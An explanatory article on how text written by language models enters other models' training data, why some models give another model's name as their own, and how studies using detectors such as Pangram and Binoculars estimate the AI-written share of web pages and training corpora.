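# AI-generated text in training data, models that misname themselves, and what predicting other models' text teaches a model about itself

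## How does one model's writing become another model's training data?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train the models on very large bodies of text, including web pages. Until about 2022, people had written nearly all of the text on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026 about 24 percent of crawlable web pages held text that a language model had written or revised. New models therefore learn partly from text that older models wrote or revised.

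### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers, often billions of them) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. It repeats this over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens.

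Prediction loss measures how well the network does. It is the average surprise per token, where the surprise at a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, natural logarithms in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Suppose a text begins "The kettle is" and goes on "on the stove". If the network gives "on" a probability of 1/4, then "the" 1/2, then "stove" 1/8, the surprises are 2, 1 and 3 bits, and the loss over the three tokens is 2 bits per token. If further training raises the probability of "stove" to 1/2, the surprise at that token falls to 1 bit and the loss to about 1.33 bits. For a text of T tokens the formula is

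L = −(1/T) · Σ log₂ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over all positions.

The loss formula has no term for the author, so training pushes the network to predict a chatbot's sentence in the same way as a novelist's. Who wrote a text can still matter indirectly, because hints about the author in the earlier tokens can help the network predict what comes next and so lower the loss.

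### From base model to assistant

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of this process. It produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, a base model may answer it, but it may just as well produce more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue next-token training on example dialogues where a user asks something and an assistant answers well. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives a typical size of 0.6 billion tokens for this stage, compared with 4 trillion for pretraining. Preference training often comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model so that its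 answers score well with that second network. Direct preference optimisation uses the same kind of paired answers without the second network.

Real pipelines are more complicated than this sequence. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The developers first made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for correct final answers. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the developers therefore fine-tuned on a few thousand conversational examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on broader data, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. Some developers also add a "mid-training"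 stage between pretraining and post-training. For K2-V2, a model with unusually open documentation, that stage used about 2.7 trillion tokens, based on the stage sizes reported in *K2-V2* (2025).

### Three ways in

One model's text enters another model's training data when developers scrape it by accident, add it on purpose as synthetic data, or train the second model on the first model's answers (distillation).

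Scraping mostly affects pretraining because that stage uses web text in bulk. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that copies a large sample of the public web about once a month and gives the archive away. Common Crawl says its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. Developers usually train on filtered versions of the archive, made by themselves or others. Filtered versions supplied more than 80 percent of the training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found them in the training data of at least 64 percent of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023. Web pages seldom have a label showing whether a person or a model wrote the text. If someone pastes a chatbot's answer into a forum, the next archive can include it with the rest of the page.

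In a supplement to the R1 paper, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek states that it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It adds that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI models, but that it did not deliberately include such answers during the final phase of pretraining. Its intent mattered because media reports in January 2025 had suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but accepted that a base model trained on the web takes in whatever AI-generated text is already there. The company has not published the training data, so outsiders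 largely have to trust its account of what it intended.

Developers add synthetic data deliberately, usually because good web text is running short relative to what they want to train on. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes the common method. Developers prompt an instruction-tuned model (one that has already been through post-training) to rewrite each document in a web collection in some useful form, then mix the results with other data. The best configuration in that study was used to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

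In a larger effort, the data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, a model from the company Arcee, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion of these were web text that a model had reworded, for instance by turning articles into questions and answers. The facts in such text come from the source page, which a person may well have written, but the wording comes from a model. Because the rewriting model has already been trained as an assistant, the new model sees an assistant's style of writing during pretraining, long before it sees its first example dialogue.

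Synthetic data usually goes into pretraining and mid-training. Synthetic questions and answers make up about 15.8 percent of K2-V2's pretraining mix. Its developers relied on synthetic data more heavily in mid-training, for which they collected over 250 million math problems and had openly available models write the reasoning and solutions.

Distillation normally happens during post-training. A developer collects prompts, sends them to another model (the "teacher"), stores its answers, and fine-tunes the new model (the "student") to predict those answers token by token, so that the student learns to behave like the teacher. DeepSeek used R1 as a teacher for several smaller models, and Guo and colleagues report that these reasoned better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same small models. The teacher can also belong to another company. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) replaced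 answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from the newer GPT-4.1 in the example dialogues for its open model Olmo 3, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). Distillation is a common practice, but OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models.

A student model can pick up unwanted habits along with its teacher's skill. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that, while preparing OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, the developers noticed that model-written prompts mentioning a date cutoff were associated with the model inventing cutoff dates for its own knowledge and opening answers with "As an AI language model...". They removed those prompts for two sizes of the model.

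These routes overlap. K2-V2's worked solutions were generated as synthetic data, but their effect is close to that of distillation. The same ChatGPT answer could enter a pretraining corpus because a crawler found it on a forum, or a fine-tuning set because a developer asked ChatGPT for it. It is often hard to tell from the finished model alone which of these happened.

### Where a model's name comes from

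Pretraining does not give a model a name. The corpus mixes the writing of a huge number of authors, and no document in it is marked as the model's own. Most of the corpus predates the model's release, so it contains few pages about the model. When asked "What is your name?", a base model produces whatever answer fits the surrounding text, such as a musician's name in an interview with a musician.

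Šekrst tested how base models use the first person. She drew 42,500 continuations from Pythia-410M, a small model whose training text dates from before chatbot transcripts were common. Only 62 contained a first-person statement of being an AI, and inspection showed that all of them were accidental. The base version of OLMo 2, whose corpus does include chatbot transcripts, wrote about AI systems in the third person in 29 percent of its continuations. First-person statements were far rarer, and 74 percent of them came from prompts asking for a story about a chatbot. The ratio of first-person to third-person cases was 0.065 over the whole pretraining run and 1.95 after post-training.

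Phrase counts in the training data support this. "As an AI language model" never occurs in Pythia's corpus, and it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a corpus close to the one behind OLMo 2. In OLMo 2's fine-tuning dialogues, it occurs between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion. These models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the exact ratios may well differ in larger ones. But it is hard to see how a base model of any size would get a settled name unless its developers put one into the pretraining text.

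Developers normally supply the name in post-training, with example dialogues in which the user asks who the assistant is and the assistant gives its name and maker. This takes few examples. Tülu 3, another Ai2 model, had about 940,000 prompts in its fine-tuning data, and only 220 of them dealt with its identity, according to *Chunky Post-Training* (2026). Those were enough for the model to name Ai2 as its maker, but it sometimes named Ai2 as the maker of other companies' models too.

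The other usual source is the system prompt, a block of text that the company running the chatbot places before the user's first message. It often opens by stating which model the assistant is and who made it, so the model only has to repeat this. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested models' answers to identity questions on their public websites and through the programming interfaces that developers use, where the company's system prompt is normally absent. Through the programming interface, a model ostensibly identical to the GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website showed considerable confusion, especially when asked which version of Claude it was.

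Even a well-trained name is tied more to the assistant role than to the network. In examples from *Many Are My Names* (2026), Google's Gemma calls itself Gemma when it answers as an assistant and Lyra when the prompt sets up a fantasy character. How a model describes itself also depends on the prompt's format. When Šekrst gave post-trained models tasks without the hidden markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, most of the trained self-description disappeared and the models went back to writing much as base models do.

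### Two puzzles

Many models give another model's name as their own, which is odd if developers supply the name. This is misidentification, a model's statement that it is a different model or that a different company made it. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini-Pro, in reply to a question in Chinese, gave its name as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. In December 2024, developers noticed that DeepSeek's V3 often gave its name as ChatGPT, according to the news report *DeepSeek may have used Google’s Gemini to train its latest model*.

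The other puzzle is what a network learns from predicting text written by a network much like itself. Some people argue that training on such text rewards a model for modelling its own kind of system, and so for a form of self-knowledge. This is a stronger claim than saying that a model can recognise AI-generated text, which a detector can do without knowing anything about itself, or that it can imitate another model, as a student model can perfectly imitate ChatGPT's answers, including the name, without being ChatGPT. Self-knowledge here requires a self-model, meaning information inside the network about its own nature or behaviour that it uses to make predictions. During pretraining, DeepSeek-V3-Base had to predict web pages that included some answers written by OpenAI models. Like those models, it was a large network trained to continue text, and it may or may not have learned to use that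 similarity in its predictions.

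## How much of the web is written by AI?

In the latest measurements, AI-generated text appears on between a tenth and a quarter of existing web pages, and on between a third and a half of new ones. The measurements differ mainly because the researchers counted different pages. AI detectors also make mistakes, which only some of the researchers corrected for. A 2022 report from Europol, the European Union's police agency, had estimated that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

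### Four measurements

Visokay and colleagues conducted the widest survey, sampling pages in every language from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They estimate that the AI-written share was 23.6 percent in August 2026, and their statistical model gives a 95 percent probability that the true share was between 22.9 and 24.4 percent. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

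Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study by Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. They sampled only the English pages of Common Crawl. In July 2026, 10 percent of those pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. The share was 35 percent among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

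In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied only newly published websites, drawn from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of saved web pages. By mid-2025, their detector classified about 35 percent of these new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* gives the highest figure. Graphite is a marketing firm that specialises in search engine optimisation (SEO), or helping clients' pages rank well in search results, so it has a business interest in how people see AI-written articles. It found that articles with mostly AI-generated text made up 35.9 percent of new English articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 49.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025. The share has been level since, at 49.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

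| Study | Sample | Detector | What counts as AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, 2019 to 2026, with at least 500 characters of main text | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars on pages containing English | Fully generated or AI-edited, corrected for detector error | 23.6% of pages, August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, 10,000 from each of 49 snapshots, 2021 to 2026 | Open Pangram | A score of at least 0.2 out of 1, uncorrected | 10% of pages, July 2026; 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release |
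| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived between August 2022 and May 2025, longest paragraph at least 100 words | Pangram v3 | Fully generated or AI-assisted, uncorrected | About 35% of new sites, mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles and listicles of at least 100 words, dated January 2020 to March 2026 | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | Mostly AI-generated or AI-assisted | 49.9% of new articles, early 2026 |

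All of these results include both fully generated text and some text that a person wrote and a model then revised. The boundary between the two is blurry. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* points out that a writer may use AI for the outline, the draft or the editing. This made little difference in Graphite's sample, because Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9 percent of the articles.

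The four studies are also less independent than they look, because all of them used a detector from one company, Pangram Labs. Pangram gave free credits to Visokay's team and a research grant to Dolezal's, and both teams state that it had no say in their research. If Pangram's detectors consistently misjudge some kinds of text, all four results share that error. Graphite found a similar trend using detectors from other companies, GPTZero and Copyleaks, which is some reassurance.

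### Old pages and new pages

The figures of 24 and 10 percent cover all the pages in a snapshot, whatever their age. Dolezal's and Graphite's figures cover only the pages that appeared in a given month or quarter. The first two figures are lower because many pages on the web are older than ChatGPT.

The stock share can keep rising after the flow has levelled off. Suppose the web has 100 pages, 10 of them AI-generated, and gains 20 pages a year, half of them AI-generated. After one year, 20 of 120 pages are AI-generated (16.7 percent), after two years 30 of 140 (21.4 percent), and after three years 40 of 160 (25 percent). In general, if a share s of N existing pages is AI-generated, and n new pages arrive with a share f, the stock share rises by

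(f − s) · n / (N + n)

which is positive as long as f is larger than s. So there is no conflict between Graphite's plateau near 50 percent and a stock that is still climbing towards 25.

The speed of the climb is harder to explain. In the example, the yearly rise shrinks from 6.7 points to 4.8 and then 3.6 because the gap between new and old pages narrows, but the real rise sped up. Growth in the flow during 2023 and 2024 explains some of that. But if we use Graphite's figures for f, the gap between f and s was only slightly wider after January 2025 than its average over the previous two years, while the yearly rise in the stock went up by about three quarters. Something outside Graphite's sample of English articles probably changed as well. Shop pages and company sites may still have been catching up with articles in their use of AI, and site owners may have been rewriting old pages with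 AI. Visokay and colleagues found that the yearly rise went from 2.7 points to 9.2 on pages that mix English with another language.

Pew's two figures are consistent in the same way. If 35 percent of the pages published since ChatGPT's release carry signs of AI authorship, and the detector wrongly flags about 1 percent of older pages, an overall share of 10 percent implies that about a quarter of the pages are newer than ChatGPT. This is only a rough check because, according to Pew Research Center, just 10 to 15 percent of pages in a snapshot carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random subset of the web.

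Pew also compares its 35 percent with the same figure from Dolezal and colleagues. The match is partly luck, because Pew's figure is an average over everything published between late 2022 and July 2026, while the figure from Dolezal and colleagues is for sites that were new in the first half of 2025.

The gap between their 35 percent and Graphite's 50 percent probably comes from the kind of page sampled. Graphite kept only articles and listicles, which marketers produce in bulk, and a random sample of articles can include many from one prolific site. Dolezal's team took one page per site, according to the comparison of methods in Visokay and colleagues, so a site with ten thousand generated articles would count once. An audit by Russell and colleagues, cited by Visokay's team, found AI use in roughly 9 percent of 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in summer 2025, so much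 of Graphite's 50 percent must come from other kinds of publisher.

### How detectors work

Nobody can look up whether a person or an AI wrote a web page, so all of these studies rely on software that guesses from the text. The detectors with publicly known methods fall into two kinds.

Open Pangram is a classifier. Its developers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, on texts labeled human-written, AI-edited or fully AI-generated. The AI texts came from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The classifier gives each new text a score from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and the researcher chooses the threshold above which a page counts as AI-written.

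A classifier like this works best on text that resembles its training examples. When Dolezal and colleagues tested Pangram v3 on successive OpenAI models, it detected text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o but missed text from two older base models, davinci-002 and babbage-002. This suggests that the classifier has learned to recognize how chatbots write, rather than language model output in general. These misses hardly affect counts of AI-written web pages, since few people published text from those older models.

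Binoculars needs no labelled examples. It relies on the fact that text from one language model is usually unsurprising to another. Low surprise alone would be a poor test, because some human writing, such as a standard legal notice, is very predictable, and because a model with an odd assignment writes surprising text. Binoculars therefore compares the surprise with a baseline. It runs two closely related models over the text (in Visokay's study, Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version) and computes

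score = (average surprise of one model at the actual tokens) / (average surprise expected if the tokens came from the other model's predictions)

The score is the logarithm of the text's perplexity, a standard measure of how hard a text is to predict, divided by a baseline, the logarithm of its cross-perplexity. If the log perplexity is 3 bits per token and the baseline is 4 bits, the score is 0.75. A person writing on the same subject might make less predictable choices, raising the log perplexity to 4.2 bits and the score to 1.05. The method classifies texts that score below a chosen cut-off as AI-generated.

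Binoculars scores can change when an article is surrounded by web page code. In Dolezal's tests, GPT-4o articles averaged 0.745 as plain text and 0.823 when the researchers embedded them in a web page's code, and the share that Binoculars detected fell from 100 percent to 88.6 percent.

### How often detectors are wrong

Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Sensitivity is the share of AI-generated texts it flags. Specificity is the share of human-written texts it leaves unflagged, so a specificity of 0.98 means it wrongly flags 2 percent of human texts.

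Sensitivity depends heavily on the test material. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram flagged 72.0 percent of the machine text in RAID, a benchmark of mostly 2023-era output, and Binoculars flagged 72.7 percent. On 258 texts that people had written with current models, Open Pangram flagged 94 percent and Binoculars 34 percent. Open Pangram flagged only 36.3 percent of fully generated texts in languages other than English. Pangram's newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, flagged 70.8 percent of the same texts, so they contained signs of AI that the open version missed.

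Graphite measured far better performance. It generated 2,000 articles with each of GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and each of its three detectors missed less than 2 percent on average. But these were easy cases, because Graphite made every article from a 100-word summary and nobody edited the results. Real web pages come from many models and prompts, and people often rework the text, so sensitivity on the web is probably lower. Nobody has measured it directly, because that would take a large set of recent web pages of known origin.

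Specificity is easier to measure, because people wrote nearly everything on the web before ChatGPT, so almost any flag on an old page is a mistake. Graphite's detectors wrongly flagged 1.4 to 1.8 percent of 15,700 older articles. In Visokay's sample, Open Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022, and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular websites, which suggests page templates trigger the detector. To check that these were mistakes and not early AI text, the team ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

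### Correcting the count

With known error rates, a researcher can work back from the share of flagged pages to the true share. Flags come from AI-generated pages that the detector catches and from human pages that it flags by mistake. If p is the true share, then

flagged share = p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · (1 − specificity)

and solving for p gives

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

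If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 10 percent of pages, the estimated share that is AI-generated is p = (0.10 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.83, or about 9.6 percent. Out of 1,000 pages, about 96 are AI-generated and 904 are human-written. The detector flags 82 of the AI pages and 18 of the human pages, for a total of 100. The 18 false positives nearly offset the 14 AI pages it misses, so the raw 10 percent is close to the corrected estimate.

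With other error rates, false positives and missed AI pages do not cancel out. The table shows the true share of AI pages for different detectors when each flags 10 percent of pages. The sensitivity of 0.72 is Open Pangram's on RAID, and 0.36 is its sensitivity outside English. The specificity of 0.955 corresponds to the 4.5 percent of old English pages that it wrongly flagged as AI-written.

| Sensitivity | True share at specificity 0.99 | at 0.98 | at 0.955 |
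|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9.1% | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.85 | 10.7% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| 0.72 | 12.7% | 11.4% | 8.1% |
| 0.36 | 25.7% | 23.5% | 17.5% |

Moderate changes in sensitivity move the estimated true share by a point or two. But if the detector misses most AI-generated text, the same raw 10 percent implies a true share of 17 to 26 percent. Specificity matters most while AI-generated pages are rare, because false alarms can then make up much of the flagged total. As the flagged share grows, missed texts become the larger problem. At 30 percent flagged and a specificity of 0.98, lowering the assumed sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.72 raises the estimated true share from 33.7 to 40 percent.

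Visokay and colleagues built the same logic into a larger statistical model. It uses the old pages to estimate specificity separately by language, page length, domain type and a site's position in the web's link network, and takes sensitivity from benchmarks. It also lets both rates shift once after 2021, because newer language models write differently and web pages change.

The 24 percent estimate depends on that last assumption. Across the versions of the model that kept the one-time shift and allowed the AI share to change over time, the August 2026 estimate stayed between 22.3 and 24.2 percent. With no shift at all it was 27.7 percent, though that version fitted the data much worse. In a pilot run on part of the data, the team let specificity drift gradually from one snapshot to the next, and the final share ranged from 9 to 22 percent, depending on how much drift they allowed. The team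 could not tell from the data whether this version or the reported one was correct. A detector may flag more pages each year because AI-generated text has become more common or because the detector has become worse at recognising human text, and the flags alone are not enough to determine which. The published interval of 22.9 to 24.4 percent therefore understates the uncertainty about how much of the web is AI-generated.

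The second detector, Binoculars, flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. This is far below its benchmark performance, so the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram.

Some evidence does not depend on a detector. Bestvater and colleagues searched pages published after ChatGPT's release for habits of style that chatbots are known for. Between early 2023 and 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. Some people have no doubt picked up these habits from chatbots, so the counts can't be converted into a share of pages. But they make it unlikely that the rise is only due to detectors getting worse.

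### Why the same detector gives 10 percent and 24 percent

Pew and Visokay's team both ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl, a month apart. Pew looked only at English pages, and the gap between their estimates widens when Visokay's is also limited to English. Visokay's English-only estimate is 32.8 percent, more than three times Pew's.

Most of the gap comes from which pages each team counted. Visokay and colleagues kept a page only if it had at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words) after software had removed menus and other boilerplate. Only 58 percent of captured pages passed, and the rest were mostly pages such as login screens and navigation pages. Counting all the rejected pages as free of AI text would have lowered the team's estimate from 32.8 percent to about 19 percent. Pew Research Center used the whole body text of each page and reports no minimum length. A near-empty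 page therefore counts as human-written, and menus and footers can lower the score of a longer page that contains an AI-generated article. Visokay's team estimates that its detector would flag roughly 13 to 19 percent of pages if it counted every English capture and left the boilerplate in. Pew's result was 10 percent, so at least three points remain unexplained, although the team describes its range as bracketing that result.

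The difference in thresholds probably accounts for some of the remainder. Pew counted any page that scored 0.2 or more, a cut-off it chose to match the results of Pangram's commercial detector. Visokay's team set theirs so that the detector would flag 1 percent of the human texts in a benchmark. These rules need not give the same cut-off, and results on pages from before ChatGPT suggest that they didn't. Pew's setup flagged about 1 percent of such pages, compared with 4.5 percent of the English-only ones in Visokay's sample. Part of that difference arose because Visokay's team deliberately sampled many pages from the best-connected sites, where false alarms were most common. Weighting each group of sites by its share of pages lowers the 4.5 percent to roughly 3.2, still about three times Pew's rate. A setup that flags more human pages will usually flag more lightly edited AI text too.

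Correcting for detector errors explains less of the difference. With a specificity of 0.99, which matches Pew's own false positive rate, and a sensitivity of 0.72, the correction raises Pew's estimate from 10 percent to 12.7 percent, as in the table above. The sampling designs should not matter much either, because Pew's simple random sample already mirrors the snapshot, and Visokay's team weighted their sample to match the same population of pages, apart from the ones they excluded.

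The two figures measure different things, and neither is wrong. Pew's is closer to the share of all English pages that show signs of AI, including empty and near-empty ones. For language model training, the share among pages with real text is more relevant, because developers' filters tend to remove near-empty pages. Visokay's figure is therefore more useful for that purpose, even though it depends on more assumptions.

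### Where AI-generated text is most common

The share varies a lot between websites. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, which measures how many other domains link to a domain and how well connected those domains are. The top group of about 900 domains includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. In August 2026, 11.6 percent of the pages in this group had AI-generated text. The share was 27.5 percent in the least connected group, which holds nine tenths of all domains. These are mostly the sites of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, such as a German hair salon and a Swedish rabbit breeder.

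The two least connected groups hold about 70 percent of the pages and account for 79 percent of the growth in AI-generated text since December 2021. Most of that growth came from a rising share of AI-generated text within these groups, and very little from the groups getting bigger. The pattern also holds when the team gives every group the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain types.

Commercial sites have more AI-generated text than public institutions. Visokay's team estimates 29.5 percent for pages on .com domains, 14.6 percent for .org, 6.1 percent for .edu and 5.8 percent for .gov. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew found a similar pattern at lower levels in 2026, with about 9 percent for .com, 4.6 percent for .org, and around 1 percent for both .edu and .gov. Pew's .edu and .gov figures are rough, since it had only 669 .gov pages for that period and the detector flagged about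 five of them.

For pages without any English, Visokay's estimate is 17.0 percent, roughly half the figure for English-only pages. The higher share for English looks reliable because it held in every version of the model. The size of the gap is much less certain. Only Open Pangram scored the non-English pages, the estimate of its sensitivity on them comes from a benchmark of 2023-era text that leaves out French, Spanish and Japanese, and reasonable changes to the model gave non-English estimates from 13.3 to 18.4 percent.

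The AI-generated share is also higher for longer pages, at 30.2 percent for pages of 300 words or more and 15.2 percent for those under 150 words. But detectors are less reliable on short texts, and the model uses the same sensitivity for every length, so some of this difference may come from AI-generated text that the detectors missed on short pages.

All of these figures leave out large parts of the internet. Crawlers cannot reach pages behind a login or inside an app, and some sites block them, so much of the text on the big social media platforms is missing. Individual posts, comments and reviews are also usually too short for the detectors, so the surveys cannot show how much of that writing is AI-generated.

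## How much AI-generated text reaches the training corpus?

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows what share of the training tokens came from another model. The company may not know either, since no detector can sort trillions of tokens reliably. The 24 percent figure for the web is a poor guide because it counts pages in one recent snapshot. A training corpus contains tokens from many snapshots and other sources, and developers have often filtered out most of the web text. Scraping alone therefore probably gives a corpus a smaller AI-generated share than the newest snapshot has. But developers also add synthetic data deliberately, and it can easily exceed the AI-generated text they scrape.

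### From pages to tokens

If long pages are more likely to contain AI-generated text, pages with such text make up a larger share of tokens than of pages, because long pages contribute more tokens. Visokay and colleagues report that in August 2026, 54.3 percent of pages with enough text to classify had 300 words or more, 25.1 percent had 150 to 299, and 20.6 percent had fewer. Suppose that AI-generated text appears on 30 percent of the long pages, 17 percent of the middle group and 15 percent of the short ones, which fits the overall figure of 24 percent, and that the three groups average 900, 220 and 100 words per page. Under these assumptions, about 28 percent of all words are on pages with AI-generated text, and those pages are on average about 1.3 times as long as the others.

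The age of the snapshots matters more, and it lowers the share of AI-generated text. A single snapshot doesn't hold enough text to train a large model, so the corpus also draws on older ones. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that about 200 billion tokens remained after one Common Crawl snapshot was cleaned and deduplicated, without any quality filter. At that yield, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base would take more than 70 snapshots.

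Developers combine web pages from many years. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that FineWeb-2, a corpus in over 1,000 languages, draws on 96 snapshots of the web from summer 2013 to April 2024. The model's developers took German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish text from this corpus, so a 2026 model can learn from web pages collected no later than April 2024. Visokay's team estimates that 7.0 percent of .com pages had AI-generated text at about that time, compared with 29.5 percent in August 2026. The team's survey covers 71 snapshots, starting in 2019. If a developer drew equally on all of them, the yearly rises that the team reports imply that roughly 6 percent of the pages would have AI-generated text.

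Deduplication could raise or lower the share of AI-generated text. The usual method, MinHash, turns each document into a short numerical signature of its word sequences, so that software can find documents with mostly the same wording and keep only one. This reduces a thousand copies of a news agency's report to one, but it may keep all thousand articles that a chatbot wrote on the same subject, because the chatbot worded each one slightly differently. But some developers deduplicate each snapshot separately, so an old page that Common Crawl captured twenty times can enter the corpus twenty times, which gives extra weight to text from before ChatGPT.

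Corpora also contain books, code, scientific papers and other material from outside the web crawl. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) suggests that users of FineWeb, an open English web corpus, add code datasets and curated sources such as Wikipedia. Developers often train on sources like these more than once, which further reduces the weight of ordinary web pages. Some of this material is AI-generated too, though older books and papers are mostly free of AI-generated text.

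### What quality filters keep

Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, built the FineWeb dataset by filtering Common Crawl. Its software drops pages from unwanted addresses, extracts the main text, keeps only English, removes repetitive or badly formed documents, deduplicates the rest and masks personal information. None of these steps checks whether a person wrote the text. After filtering, the first release contained 15 trillion tokens.

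Hugging Face's 2024 write-up *FineWeb* describes a much stricter filter for an offshoot called FineWeb-Edu. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated about 500,000 documents from 0 to 5 for educational value. The team trained a small classifier to reproduce those ratings, ran it over all of FineWeb and discarded everything that scored below 3. This removed 92 percent of the text and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

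A filter that keeps a fraction k of a corpus can make any one kind of text up to 1/k times as common. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, describes a case close to that limit. Its developers inserted questions from standard tests into a large web corpus and ranked every document with several quality classifiers. The classifier from DCLM, another open corpus, placed all the questions from two of the tests in the top 5 percent. Keeping only that 5 percent would make those questions about 20 times as common in the training data.

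The reason these test questions ranked highly may also apply to AI-generated text. The DCLM classifier learned to separate general web text from two kinds of "good" example, which were popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and model-written instructions from the OpenHermes 2.5 dataset. Because some of its good examples were model-written, the classifier may well give higher scores to web pages in a chatbot's style.

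*GneissWeb* (2025) relied even more on model-written examples. It trained a classifier on 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative documents. Mixtral, a model from Mistral AI, wrote 190,000 of the positives, including textbooks, stories and how-to articles. The rest were web documents rated by a larger Mixtral model. A classifier could do very well on this task by learning to recognise Mixtral's prose, without learning much about quality.

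Other filters probably reduce the share of AI-generated text. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) describes a step in standard curation that filters out highly irregular or highly predictable text. A language model can usually predict another model's text well, so this step should remove AI-generated text more often than human text. A filter for educational value may also favour university pages, and AI-generated text is rare on .edu sites.

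It isn't clear which of these effects is stronger, and the balance could differ between corpora. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-Filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* examined six open corpora, all made from Common Crawl with similar steps. Neural networks identified which corpus a single passage came from much more accurately than people could. If small differences in filtering leave traces that strong, the share of AI-generated text measured in one corpus may be a poor estimate for another.

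### An illustrative calculation

The effects above combine into one formula for the share T of training tokens that come from scraped AI-generated text:

T = [p · r · q / (p · r · q + 1 − p)] · c · w

Here p is the share of pages in recent snapshots that contain AI-generated text, r is the length of those pages relative to other pages, and q is how likely their text is to survive deduplication and filtering, relative to other text. The last two factors account for dilution, where c is the share of web tokens that come from recent snapshots and w is the share of all training tokens that come from the web.

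This example uses p = 0.24 and r = 1.3. It assumes that half of the web tokens come from snapshots as recent as August 2026, and that the other half come from before 2023 and contain no AI-generated text, so c = 0.5. Web text makes up 80 of every 100 distinct tokens, and the developers train twice on the other 20, which are also assumed to contain no AI-generated text. For every 100 distinct tokens, the model therefore sees 120 tokens, 80 of them from the web, so w = 2/3. The table shows the AI-generated share at each step for three values of q.

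| Share of AI-generated text | Filters halve its chances (q = 0.5) | Filters are neutral (q = 1) | Filters double its chances (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in a recent snapshot | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Tokens, before filtering | 29.1% | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Tokens, after filtering | 17.0% | 29.1% | 45.1% |
| After mixing in old snapshots | 8.5% | 14.6% | 22.5% |
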